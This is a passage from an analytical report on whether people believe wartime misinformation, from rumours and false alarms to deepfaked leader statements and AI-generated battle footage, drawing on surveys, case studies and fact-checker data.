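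Silverman found a similar pattern in Pakistan. By one count, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, American drone strikes there killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. Many Pakistanis thought the strikes killed people indiscriminately, but those in the tribal areas where the strikes took place had a more accurate picture. Large opinion surveys were not possible in those areas at the time, so the evidence about their residents is weaker than the evidence from Iraq.

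Silverman's data on Syria do include a general question about telling true from false. *Truth Discernment and Personal Exposure in the Syrian Civil War*, a later chapter of his book, uses interviews that another researcher, Justin Schon, held with 179 Syrian refugees in Turkey. Schon asked whether they could distinguish rumours from accurate information while they were still in Syria, and 73.7% said yes. The predicted share saying yes was about 60% among people who had seen none of three kinds of violence (a battle, a beating or torture, and a killing) and about 90% among those who had seen all three. People who had stayed longer in wartime Syria also tended to be more confident.

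Silverman acknowledges that confidence is not the same as skill. He also suggests that witnessing violence teaches people more than suffering it, because only witnessing had a statistically significant link with confidence. Given their margins of error, the two estimates are close enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

The refugees' own stories are more informative. One refugee from Damascus said, "I did not believe what I could not see." A man from Aleppo rejected the government's claim that demonstrations were full of weapons because he had been to many and had seen none. Another refugee heard that bodies were lying in a nearby park, did not believe it, went to look and found them.

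People who had learned to doubt reports rejected true ones along with false ones until they had proof. A third man from Aleppo heard, correctly, that the government would close the only passage between the two halves of the city, but he did not believe it. A man from Homs dismissed reports of a massacre in the central square until the next morning. If such a report had been a warning, the proof might have come too late.

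### Local knowledge, stakes and prior beliefs

The experiments and the surveys put people in very different positions, so their different results are not surprising. Bago's participants became credulous when they had seven seconds, no way to check and no reason to care. War made the man who walked to the park in Aleppo sceptical, but he had time to see for himself and a great deal at stake. Danger probably improves judgement when people can check a claim before they have to act on it, and worsens it when they cannot.

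Local knowledge helps only with things that people can observe. *When Misinformation Means the Difference Between Life and Death* (Colley, 2026), a review of Silverman's book, discusses why people who have suffered from Covid or extreme weather often still believe falsehoods about them. Silverman suggests that they feel the effects but cannot see the cause. Much of what synthetic media shows in wartime is also out of sight. A resident can tell whether enemy soldiers are in the main square, but he is no more able than a stranger on another continent to see whether the president has recorded a surrender message in a bunker, and he may have lost his internet connection.

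Colley notes that refugees may become as easy to mislead as anyone else once they lose touch with events on the ground. Emigrant communities are especially vulnerable because they tend to care intensely about the war and hear about it from partisan sources.

High stakes give people a reason to find out the truth, as Silverman argues, but they also make it sensible to act on a warning when there is no time to check it. Feeling threatened also seems to matter. In *Rumor Has It*, Greenhill and Oppenheim (2017) surveyed people in areas of Thailand and the Philippines affected by insurgencies and found that belief in rumours depended on a person's worldview, how threatened they felt, and whether they had heard the rumour before. They found no evidence that education, income, age or gender made a difference.

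Feeling threatened is different from living near the fighting, so the finding about threat does not necessarily contradict Silverman's. Someone in a quiet city can be terrified of an insurgency he has never seen, while a villager in the middle of it knows which roads are dangerous. People who are frightened and cut off from the events may be the easiest to mislead, though neither Silverman nor Greenhill and Oppenheim tested that combination directly. Rumours can also be true, so a person who believes more of them is not necessarily worse at telling true claims from false ones.

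Worldview may matter more than either fear or distance. In a poll of Iraqis in the summer of 2016, 82% of Sunni Arabs but only 32% of Shia agreed that the coalition was in their country to defeat ISIL, according to NSI (2017), an American research company. Many Shia saw the air strikes as part of a campaign against them. The statement was true, so in this case distrust led people into error. *How Narratives and Evidence Influence Rumor Belief in Conflict Zones* (Schon, 2020) argues that political leaders add to the problem in Syria when they compete to define how civilians should understand the war.

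People can also reject a fake mainly because of their prior beliefs, rather than because they recognise it as fake. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined reactions to an AI-generated recording in which the head of Sudan's army seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. An Israeli news presenter had posted it on X in March 2024. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust and 9.4% trust.

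This distrust is weak evidence of discernment. Of the reasons Mohamed identified in the distrustful comments, 37% were attacks on the person who had posted the recording, and only 10.3% concerned the use of AI. Many of these commenters would presumably have rejected a genuine recording from the same source. Some other commenters accepted the recording as real and defended what the general appeared to say. The comments come from people who chose to write in public, and nobody knows how many of them were in Sudan.

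Repetition does not always make a rumour more believable. Schon's interviewees repeatedly heard that President Bashar al-Assad or another senior official had been killed, and said they almost always knew the rumour was false. After each earlier rumour, the official had turned out to be alive and still in office. People may find a repeated claim persuasive until events start to refute it, and then may learn to ignore it. Those who have heard many false reports of a leader's death will be hard to convince of another, even if it is true.

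### What people do in a false alarm

False alarms show how people behave when they have reason to think they are about to be attacked, but they don't directly show what people believe. Under the rule about precautions, someone may hide in a basement even if they think the warning is almost certainly wrong.

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, mobile phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to take shelter immediately and said this was not a drill. A state employee had sent the alert during an exercise, and officials knew within minutes that there was no missile. The state's emergency agency announced this on social media at about 8:20, but did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency had no cancellation message ready, and its staff were unsure whether they needed federal approval to send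 one.

Good judgement could not have helped people much in the first minutes, because the false message came through the real warning system. North Korea had also been testing long-range missiles, so the threat was easy to believe. Some people hid in bathrooms and garages, and at least one family put children into a storm drain. Others rang relatives to say goodbye, drove to fetch family members, or carried on because they had nowhere to shelter. Many looked for confirmation, and in much of the state the outdoor sirens stayed silent, which gave more sceptical people a reason to doubt the warning.

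Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later sorted Twitter posts made during the alert and in the 38 minutes after it. During the alert, people tried to make sense of the warning, passed it on, asked whether it was genuine and expressed fear. Afterwards, they also complained that they had not known what to do and that they could not trust the authorities. People who post on Twitter during a missile alert may not be typical, but their posts show people checking the warning while they were afraid.

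The Georgian case is closer to synthetic media, because a broadcaster invented the event. On the evening of 13 March 2010, the pro-government television station Imedi aired a roughly half-hour report in the style of its normal news. According to the report, Russian tanks were heading for the capital Tbilisi, opposition politicians had sided with the invaders, and President Mikheil Saakashvili was dead. The station used real footage from Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008. A presenter said at the start that the report was a simulation of what might happen, but no label stayed on the screen, so anyone who tuned in a few minutes late saw what looked like news of an invasion.

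People ran into the streets, the emergency services received a surge of calls, and the mobile phone networks were overloaded. At the end of the report, the station made clear that it was fictional, so a viewer who had missed the introduction might have waited almost half an hour for a correction, unless someone else supplied it sooner. An angry crowd gathered outside the station that night. Press accounts do not show how many viewers believed the report, and reporters naturally sought out the most dramatic reactions.

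Viewers had good reasons to take the broadcast seriously. Russian troops had invaded nineteen months earlier, and the footage was genuine. People in Tbilisi could not disprove the report by looking out of the window, because the tanks were supposedly still on their way. The best check was to phone someone nearer the border. Many of the calls that overloaded the network were probably attempts to do this, and they made it harder for others to find out the truth.

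Newspapers described both events as mass panic. Disaster researchers usually reserve that word for uncontrolled, selfish flight, which was not the main pattern in either case. People in Hawaii who took shelter were following official instructions. Those who telephoned their families or fetched their children were thinking of others, even if they drove too fast. They were terrified, and the fear also did harm. But calling them panicked suggests that they had stopped thinking rationally, when their main problem was that the authorities took 38 minutes to send a second message.

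Describing the public's reaction as panic affects policy. Officials who expect panic have an excuse to withhold information until they are certain of it, which leaves people to act on the false report for longer.

In late 2014, families who had fled the fighting in Iraq were living in camps in the Kurdish north. According to the CDAC Network, a group of aid and media organisations, people there would read on Facebook that insurgents were less than a mile away. These rumours came from no authority, yet they emptied whole camps overnight. The families knew the war at first hand and had as much at stake as anyone in Silverman's surveys, but they were in an unfamiliar place, had only minutes to decide, and had already seen one real attack. Leaving because of a doubtful message may have been reasonable, although it could take them into greater danger than staying.

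## Fabricated statements by leaders and commanders

A fabricated statement by a leader is a false message presented as the words of a head of state, minister or commander. It carries more authority than anonymous Facebook posts like those that emptied the camps in northern Iraq. Soldiers normally have to obey a genuine order to surrender, and residents have good reason to leave town if their president tells them to, so a convincing fake could do great harm within minutes. Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many attempts since 2022 but have found very little proof that anyone acted on them.

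### The Zelensky surrender video

Hackers broke into Ukraine 24, a national television channel, on 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion. They used its news ticker to run a message in Zelensky's name urging Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), a same-day account from a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports that the message also claimed Zelensky had tried to take the Donbas region, failed, and fled Kyiv.

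The hackers also got into a news website, Today, but accounts differ on what they put there. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) describes the video itself appearing briefly on the station's site, while WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) mentions only a still from it. The channel's own statement, translated in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), mentions only the ticker and the website. Television viewers therefore seem to have seen the call to surrender only as text in the ticker.

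The video lasts about a minute. The fake Zelensky says that he has had to make difficult decisions, that the defence of Ukraine has failed and that he is resigning. He advises Ukrainians to lay down their weapons and go back to their families. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy Deepfake* quotes him as telling them, "You should not die in this war."

The deepfake of Volodymyr Zelenskyy was poorly made. The lip movements were passable, but the head was too large for the body, which barely moved, and the voice and accent were wrong. Shayan Sardarizadeh, who verifies footage for the BBC, ranked it "among the worst of all time" in a post quoted in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022).

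The fake was already out when the channel announced the hack. Minutes after the announcement, Zelensky posted a video calling the fake a childish provocation and saying that the only people who should lay down their arms were Russian soldiers. His government had warned people two weeks earlier, on 2 March, to expect a video of this kind. Meta, YouTube and Twitter removed copies, although Twitter let people share the video to expose it. Users of Russia's VKontakte kept spreading it.

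One copy of the deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video had more than 120,000 views on Twitter, according to *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war* (Holroyd and Olorunselu, 2022). The New Arab's *Russia accused of deep fake video* puts the total on Twitter in the hundreds of thousands. Some people saw a version that a journalist had already labelled as fake. Nobody knows how many viewers were in Ukraine or in its army.

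Sources give three incompatible accounts of how the video affected its audience. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022), it caused panic. Hetzner and Kahn wrote that it "didn't fool anyone". According to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), pro-Kremlin Telegram channels conceded that the video was fake, then boasted that it had still led some Ukrainian troops to surrender. None of these accounts includes evidence. The Telegram channels' claim is the easiest to doubt, because Russia would have had every reason to film the soldiers who surrendered.

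In the best study of reactions, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. They counted 109 comments on the technical quality of the fakes, many of them complaints that the Zelensky video was worse than people had expected, and 36 that treated the news as foreseen. Fewer expressed worry (27), shock (6) or confusion (6). The researchers deliberately left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, so they measured how Western Europeans and North Americans talked about the fake and can't settle how Ukrainians and Russians reacted.

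There is one sign that some people took the fabricated Zelensky video seriously. DFRLab found Russian commenters who guessed that Zelensky had posted it himself in desperation, and who took the denial as a change of mind rather than as evidence that the video was fake.

The fake was poorly timed as well as poorly made. Zelensky had been posting videos from Kyiv, so people had plenty of recent footage to compare it with and knew where to look for his answer. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian defence technology, told WIRED that a more professional video, released during a more successful Russian advance on Kyiv, could have caused a lot of confusion. The fake had several disadvantages at once, so this case can't show which mattered most.

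### Martial law on Russian radio

The false address by Vladimir Putin on 5 June 2023 was better made and better timed. Radio listeners in Russia's Rostov, Belgorod and Voronezh regions heard a voice much like his announce that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions at four that morning. According to the text in Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian radio stations broadcast panicky announcement by Putin* (2023), the speaker declared martial law in those three regions, promised to sign a decree on general mobilisation that day, and told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. The German broadcaster DW reported that hackers had also put the message on television channels.

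The Belgorod authorities called the recording a deepfake. That is plausible, though a good impressionist could have produced the same thing without AI.

Much of the message fitted what people near the border already knew. Belgorod was under intense shelling, armed groups had crossed from Ukraine, some residents had left in the preceding days, and Kyiv was talking about a counteroffensive. The fake also seems to have stayed on air far longer than the Ukrainian ticker message. Mir, one of the stations, said the hack lasted around 40 minutes, according to NDTV's *Russian Radio Stations Hacked, Played Fake Putin Message* (2023).

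Meduza's *Putin’s ‘martial law’ address broadcast in 3 Russian regions* (2023) reports that regional officials told people there was "no cause for concern". Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov did not call the message "utterly fake" until hours after the broadcast, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'*.

Officials did not agree on where the hack had happened. TASS (2023), the state news agency, reported that the Rostov authorities denied any station there had been hacked. The editor of Ataman FM, which social media posts had named as the source, also denied that the station had ever broadcast the address. Either the early reports were wrong about Rostov or local officials did not want to admit the breach.

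No mass evacuation followed, but this is weak evidence that listeners disbelieved the broadcast. People reportedly heard it in three regions, and only one of these, Belgorod, was among the regions whose residents it told to leave. Some people there were already leaving because of the shelling, so a small increase in departures would have been hard to attribute to the broadcast. There is no count of listeners and no survey of what they believed.

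### General Zaluzhny and the march on Kyiv

The fake videos of General Valery Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, were timed even more carefully. On 6 November 2023 Zaluzhny announced that his aide had died when an explosive device went off among the aide's birthday presents. The next evening a Ukrainian member of parliament, Volodymyr Ariev, wrote on Facebook that the defence minister had asked Zelensky to dismiss Zaluzhny. Ariev deleted the post after 20 minutes and called it a mistake.

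At 8:33 that evening, a Russian Telegram channel published the first fake. According to Kyiv Post's summary, a fake Zaluzhny claimed that Zelensky had killed the aide, would kill the general next, and was handing the country to Putin. He called civilians out to the Maidan, Kyiv's central square and the scene of earlier revolutions, and told soldiers to abandon their positions and march on the capital.

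In a second video, which appeared at 2:16 a.m., the false Zaluzhny complained that the media had dismissed his appeal as a deepfake, as he had expected. Anyone who had heard the denial could now take it as confirmation of his prediction. Both videos came from channels that used the name of Trukha, an unrelated Ukrainian network.

The fakes then spread through Georgian and Russian-language Facebook accounts and Russian websites. Myth Detector's *A DEEPFAKE Video Was Used to Announce Zaluzhnyi’s Ouster* (2023) dates the denial by Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation to 8 November, the day after the first video. RBC-Ukraine's *Russians spreading deepfakes with Ukraine's top officials* quotes a later statement by the armed forces that the country's military and political leaders were united.

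The Ukrainian fact-checkers at StopFake called the coup video a high-quality fake, while DFRLab pointed to awkward gestures and facial expressions. Andrii Yusov of Ukrainian military intelligence joked that he preferred another deepfake, in which the general and the president disagree about which occupied city to fire a missile at. RBC-Ukraine's *Deepfakes with Ukraine's army chief* (2023) also reports his view that the aim was to set Ukrainians against one another and wear down their morale.

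There was no march on Kyiv. It is harder to say whether the videos deepened suspicion between supporters of the two men, because Ariev's mistaken post and the aide's death could have done that on their own. Some months later, amid reports of Zaluzhny's dismissal, Russian Telegram channels circulated another false call for a coup, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian propagandists spread fresh fake news about Zaluzhnyi*.

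### Admissions and apologies in May 2025

The clearest documented case of a fabricated statement succeeding comes from the four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when a fake video deceived newsroom staff. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 8 May a video spread in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to tell reporters, "We regret to confirm that two JF-17 aircraft were lost". Chaudhry had given a news conference that day, at which he actually announced that Pakistan had shot down 25 Indian drones.

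Several Indian news organisations reported the admission as genuine. The fact-checking site Alt News found that News18 Bangla had broadcast part of the clip as official confirmation. The Times of India published a story under a headline about Pakistan admitting the losses, then rewrote the headline and text. The Statesman and the Free Press Journal ran similar stories that later disappeared from their sites. Other outlets and well-known journalists shared the video on social media.

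The clip was a lip-sync deepfake. Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, traced the footage to a press conference on 27 December 2024 by matching the background and the journalists in the audience. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the mouth movements. Pakistan's Express Tribune, in *FACT CHECK* (2025), instead describes the clip as footage from the 8 May news conference with a false passage spliced in. The December explanation is more convincing because Alt News independently matched the reporters, their clothes and their seats to that press conference.

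At least one X user noted on 8 May that the clip seemed to be altered with AI. Chatterjee's article appeared early the next afternoon, after readers sent the video to her organisation, BOOM, and asked whether it was real. Those readers were milling, and did a check that the newspapers had skipped.

According to an article on the magazine platform Magzter, people shared the video nearly 700,000 times on X before the investigative group Bellingcat exposed it. That can hardly be right, and the figure probably refers to views. One of the most viral fakes of the conflict, an AI-generated picture, had 9.6 million views and 12,700 reposts, or about 760 views per repost. At that rate, 700,000 shares would mean more than 500 million views.

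Even genuine shares of the Chaudhry video would be weak evidence that the people sharing it believed it. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) quotes a post from The Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers, that urged people to amplify any news damaging to Pakistan, "true or false". A YouTube channel of the same name shared the video, so some of the people who spread it may not have cared whether it was real.

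Fakes of politicians followed the same pattern, with each side circulating videos of the other's leaders admitting defeat. Indian accounts shared one of Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif. Fact Crescendo's *AI-Generated Apology Video of PM Modi Goes Viral* describes three matching clips of Indian leaders that an X user posted after the ceasefire of 10 May. They show Prime Minister Narendra Modi saying that Pakistan has "defeated us completely", Home Minister Amit Shah apologising for the treatment of Muslims, and Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar accepting defeat. The Indian government's fact-checking unit declared all three fake. People had again been sending the clips to fact-checkers, but no newspaper seems to have reported the apologies as real.

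Experienced newsrooms fell for the spokesman partly because of how Indian news organisations were working that week. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, suggested in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) that television channels were short of official information and under pressure from huge audiences. An editor at a news desk used to vet a story before it reached the presenter, but presenters now often read out what arrives on their own phones. Rumours usually form when people want more information than is available, but in this case professional journalists were passing them on.

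### Private calls and later fakes

Fakes aimed at a few people have sometimes worked better than those aimed at millions. DFRLab describes a case in which members of Ukraine's International Legion, a unit of foreign volunteers, joined a Zoom call with someone they took for former president Petro Poroshenko. The callers used doctored footage of him, with a supposedly poor connection as the excuse for its flaws. They drew the volunteers into agreeing with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky, then leaked the recording.

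In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each held a video call with a man they took for the mayor of Kyiv until his questions became strange. Twomey and colleagues think the video was probably stitched together from clips of an old interview rather than deepfaked. The quality of a forgery seems to matter less when the victim is expecting the call and is busy talking.

A fabricated statement can get on television without a hack if a broadcaster cooperates. After gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in March 2024, the Russian channel NTV broadcast an interview in which Oleksii Danilov, a senior Ukrainian security official, appeared to gloat that Moscow was "having a lot of fun". Somebody had joined two old interviews and added an AI-generated voice. Others imitate a broadcaster. Ukrinform's *Fake video* covers a false address in which Zelensky announced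 a withdrawal from the town of Avdiivka. The maker of the fake used his genuine address of 31 October 2023 and the logos of Ukrainian television.

Since May 2025, pro-Pakistani accounts have regularly posted fake videos of Indian commanders confessing to losses. In one, the speaker admits to losing six jets and 250 soldiers, and the Pakistani newspaper Dawn recorded 140,700 views for it. Another, about the loss of four French-made Rafale fighters, had 59,600 views. Dawn found that a forensic tool detected signs of manipulation in the Rafale clip only from about 27 seconds in, so the maker may have started with a genuine speech and then inserted the confession. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes the fakes as a coordinated campaign. One, which appeared within hours of an Indian fighter's fatal crash at the Dubai Air Show, showed India's air force chief criticising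 the government for buying such aircraft.

Some deepfakes also show leaders of countries outside the fighting. A fake video of Donald Trump accusing India of breaking the ceasefire with Pakistan had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025). The Indian news site The Quint found that during tensions between Israel and Iran, accounts in Pakistan shared AI-generated clips of Modi and his defence minister as proof that India was backing Israel.

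In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). A single Twitter copy of the Zelensky surrender video drew roughly as many. Lawmakers cannot order anyone to surrender, but fewer people know what they sound like, and a call for peace talks from a politician is not absurd.

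### Comparing the cases

| Fake | Delivery | Known audience | Denial | Known response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelensky tells Ukrainians to surrender, March 2022 | Hacked ticker and website, then social media | Over 120,000 views of one Twitter copy | Minutes after the channel announced the hack | Ridicule; unsupported Russian claims of surrenders |
| Putin declares martial law, June 2023 | Hacked radio and television in border regions | No figure | Hours later, from the Kremlin | No mass evacuation |
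| Zaluzhny calls for a march on Kyiv, November 2023 | Telegram channels with a borrowed name, then Facebook | No figure | Next day | No march |
| Pakistan's military spokesman admits losing two jets, May 2025 | X and WhatsApp, then Indian news outlets | Nearly 700,000 on X, probably views | Doubts the same day, fact-check the next | At least four Indian outlets reported it as fact |
| Modi, Shah and Jaishankar apologise, May 2025 | X | No figure | From the Indian government; time unclear | Requests to fact-checkers |
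| Two Ukrainian lawmakers call for surrender, August 2026 | Telegram | About 130,000 views in two weeks | Time unclear | None reported |
| Poroshenko talks to foreign volunteers, by April 2024 | Private video call | A few people | After the call | The volunteers agreed with his remarks |

Access to a trusted channel does not seem to explain which of these fakes worked. Hackers put the Zelensky and Putin messages on real stations, but neither had a confirmed effect. The Chaudhry video began with ordinary X accounts and deceived national newspapers. It reached trusted channels because journalists believed it, which gave their readers more reason to believe it too.

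The owner of a hacked channel also wants it back and can tell the same audience what happened. The Imedi broadcast in Georgia frightened people partly because the station itself was behind the false report. A trusted channel isn't enough to make a fake succeed, though it probably helps, especially by reaching people who would ignore a stranger on Telegram.

The speed of the denial does not match the results either. Zelensky replied within minutes and the Kremlin took hours, yet neither fake is known to have influenced anyone. A quick reply surely limits how many people encounter a fake without its correction, but the audience's trust in the person denying it may matter more than speed. Ukrainians had reason to believe Zelensky about his own intentions, whereas an Indian editor would expect Pakistan to deny losing aircraft whether or not it had lost them.

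A person must also be free to speak in order to deny a fabricated statement. WIRED describes a 2021 video from Myanmar in which a former minister appeared to confess to giving cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the country's deposed leader. His face and voice seemed distorted, and many people suspected the video was fake. He could not settle the question because he was in the custody of the government that was using the video.

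People's expectations better explain whether they believed a fabricated statement. Unverified reports that India had shot down two Pakistani jets were already circulating when the fabricated statement by Chaudhry seemed to confirm them, and Indian audiences wanted them to be true. Ukrainians expected Zelensky to keep fighting, and had just been warned that someone would fake a surrender. The Russians who thought he had posted the video and then lost his nerve were presumably more willing to see him as desperate.

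A weakness of this explanation is that almost any successful fake can seem in hindsight to have fitted expectations. It is safer to rely on what people were saying beforehand, as with the reports about the jets. Even then the explanation is imperfect, because the fakes about an invasion of Belgorod in June 2023 and a quarrel between Zaluzhny and Zelensky that November described believable events but had no visible result.

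The difference may lie in what each fake asked people to do. Indian journalists only had to publish a story, which they could later delete, and the volunteers on the call only had to agree with a former president. The false Putin told families to abandon their homes, and the false Zaluzhny urged soldiers to mutiny. Under the rule about precautions, people should require stronger proof before taking steps with such serious consequences. If they follow that rule, fabricated statements should be better at spreading beliefs than at getting people to follow orders, except where obeying takes little effort or risk, or there is no time to check.

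Whose leader a fake imitates also matters. The Zelensky and Zaluzhny fakes targeted the leaders' own people, who knew their voices and could see whether they were still in office. The fakes of May 2025 spread mostly among the public of the opposing country. Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, told the Reuters Institute that the news media in that conflict mainly addressed audiences in their own country. Those audiences knew less about the man being imitated and had reason to enjoy seeing him humiliated.

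### The limits of case evidence

Seven cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much. The Zelensky video was crude, implausible, expected and quickly denied, and no other case differs from it in only one of these ways. A well-made surrender video that was denied just as quickly would be more informative than several more crude ones.

The collection is also skewed, because it includes only fakes that somebody has exposed. DFRLab judged that up to April 2024 no AI-manipulated video in the war in Ukraine had fooled a broad audience. That judgement is fairly reliable for videos of presidents, who would notice a fake announcement of their own resignation. It is much less reliable for a cloned voice on a battalion's radio, which might leave no recording for a fact-checker to find.

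Governments have reasons to misreport the effects of fake statements. Ukraine gains by portraying Russian fakes as laughable, Russian channels gain by claiming that the fakes work, and Russian regional officials gain by insisting that nothing happened. Better evidence would come from records made for other purposes, such as how many soldiers surrendered on 16 March 2022 compared with the days before and after, or how many people called emergency services in Belgorod during the 40-minute hack. Armies and security services hold most of those records, and a commander who pulled his men back because of a cloned voice would have little reason to tell a reporter.

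## Fabricated footage of battles and captured towns

Zelensky could deny the fake surrender video with authority because it showed him. Nobody has the same authority to deny a fabricated video of a burning airport or a captured village. Residents may have fled, and both armies have reasons to lie. If Ukraine says it still holds a town, a sceptic can reply that it would say so even if the town had fallen.

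A leader's denial also rebuts every version of the fake at once. If the president has not resigned, all videos of his resignation are false. Exposing one fake video of a burning tower achieves much less, because the tower may be on fire anyway and the next video may be real. Forgers can also generate the same explosion from several angles. Wu and colleagues point out that images made from shared reference pictures will match one another, so the match is weak corroboration, though viewers may well mistake it for agreement among several witnesses.

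*AI on the frontlines*, an article from the EBU, the European public broadcasters' association, reports that Iran hit a terminal at Dubai's airport in the first days of the 2026 Iran war. Genuine videos showed smoke near the Burj Khalifa skyscraper, while an AI-generated one showed a rocket blowing it up. Viewers who recognised the rocket video as fake still did not know where the smoke was coming from. Many thousands of foreigners were close enough to look, but the United Arab Emirates restricts what people may publish, and some influencers deleted their footage because they were unsure what the rules allowed.

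### How common the fakes are

Fake videos of battles have drawn far larger audiences than fake videos of speeches. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's verification team found three AI-generated videos with more than 100 million views combined. They averaged over 33 million views each, compared with 120,000 for the Twitter copy of the Zelensky video. The comparison is rough, because the BBC added up views on several platforms and one person can watch a video many times.

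On 4 March 2026, when the new Iran war was five days old, the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh wrote that it might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any earlier conflict. His judgement deserves some weight because he checks such footage daily, but nobody had kept a comparable count for earlier wars.

Brookings tried to measure the change with data from Community Notes, the system in which users of X write corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if raters with differing views find it helpful, but X releases all notes, including those never shown. Brookings searched them for terms such as "deepfake", "AI-generated" and the names of AI products, and found more than 5,000 matches since the start of the war. Such notes rose from 1.5% of the total around the 2024 US election to 7–8% in the two months before Brookings published.

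These figures show that people who write notes now argue about AI much more often, but they don't measure how many posts contained AI. A note can be wrong, and the count includes notes that defend a genuine video against the charge of being AI as well as notes that expose a fake. Several notes can concern a single post. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", which people use to complain about automated accounts. The search would miss a note that says only "this never happened", even if the video was AI-generated.

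The war can't explain the whole increase either, because the share covers notes on every subject. Brookings also found earlier surges after a terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence involving immigration officers in Minnesota.

European fact-checkers have recorded a similar rise by a different method. Their network, the European Digital Media Observatory, reviewed 1,605 fact-checks from December 2025 and found that 252 of them (16%) dealt with AI-generated material, breaking the record of 14% set a month earlier. The figures appear in *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), published by GADMO, the network's German-Austrian branch. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and striking AI videos are attractive subjects, so AI's true share of all falsehoods could be lower. Still, both groups found that AI made up a growing minority of the disputed material.

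Sensity AI, which sells deepfake detection, identified more than 1,000 synthetic videos in Russian campaigns, according to a Ukrainian government body cited in Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*. Nobody can turn this count into a rate without knowing how many videos the company examined, and both the company and the Ukrainian government benefit if the problem looks large.

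### Profit and the weeping soldiers of Pokrovsk

Many people who make these videos may not care who wins. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that use synthetic presenters and mix summaries of real diplomacy and fighting with invented events. The real news probably makes the invented parts easier to accept. The videos don't disclose that AI made the pictures or the narration, apart from YouTube's automatic label for machine dubbing.

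People who make these videos for money do not need viewers to believe them. A platform that pays by the view pays the same whether a viewer is amused or terrified. Because the videos cost so little to generate, it makes sense to post many versions and repeat whichever does well. X has since threatened to suspend payments to users who post AI war videos without disclosing that they are AI-generated.

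It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a fake video was made for profit or as propaganda. In early November 2025, as Russian troops besieged the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, AI-generated videos spread that showed Ukrainian soldiers laying down their arms or saying in tears that recruiters had forced them into the army. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation called this a coordinated Russian campaign to demoralise Ukrainians and influence opinion abroad, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Disinformation About Ukrainian Military Surrender*, a page of machine-written summaries of press reports.

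Fact-checkers from the news agency AFP, who carried out the investigation for GADMO, were less certain. They examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. Many clips seemed to come from Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, and some still carried its logo. One showed a soldier walking easily with his leg in plaster, and another had an apparently headless man jumping in the background. TikTok told AFP that it had deleted accounts behind the videos, some of which had gained several million views.

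Alice Lee, who studies Russian influence for NewsGuard, told AFP that the videos were so similar across platforms and languages that she would not rule out coordination. But there was no clear evidence of it, and she thought some of the makers might just be trying to earn money on TikTok. Both could be true, since a state could start a theme that strangers then copy to attract viewers, with little further need to pay anyone. AFP also found clips on pro-Ukrainian channels of supposed Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment, many with signs of AI.

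The Pokrovsk videos exaggerated a real difficulty. Ukraine was short of soldiers and had lowered its conscription age from 27 to 25 the year before. A viewer in Germany could learn that all the weeping soldiers in the videos were synthetic and still conclude, partly from true reports, that the Ukrainian army was in trouble.

A few of the makers of this footage took faces from the internet. Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber living in exile, recognised his own face on a crying Ukrainian soldier and told his viewers that it was not him. AFP has found that propagandists increasingly use AI-generated faces or models from stock photographs, which removes the risk that a real person will complain.

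### The gate of Evin prison

Some fabricated footage shows real events. On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A short black-and-white video, apparently from a security camera, showed an explosion destroying the prison gate. International news organisations published it before specialists concluded that it was probably AI-generated.

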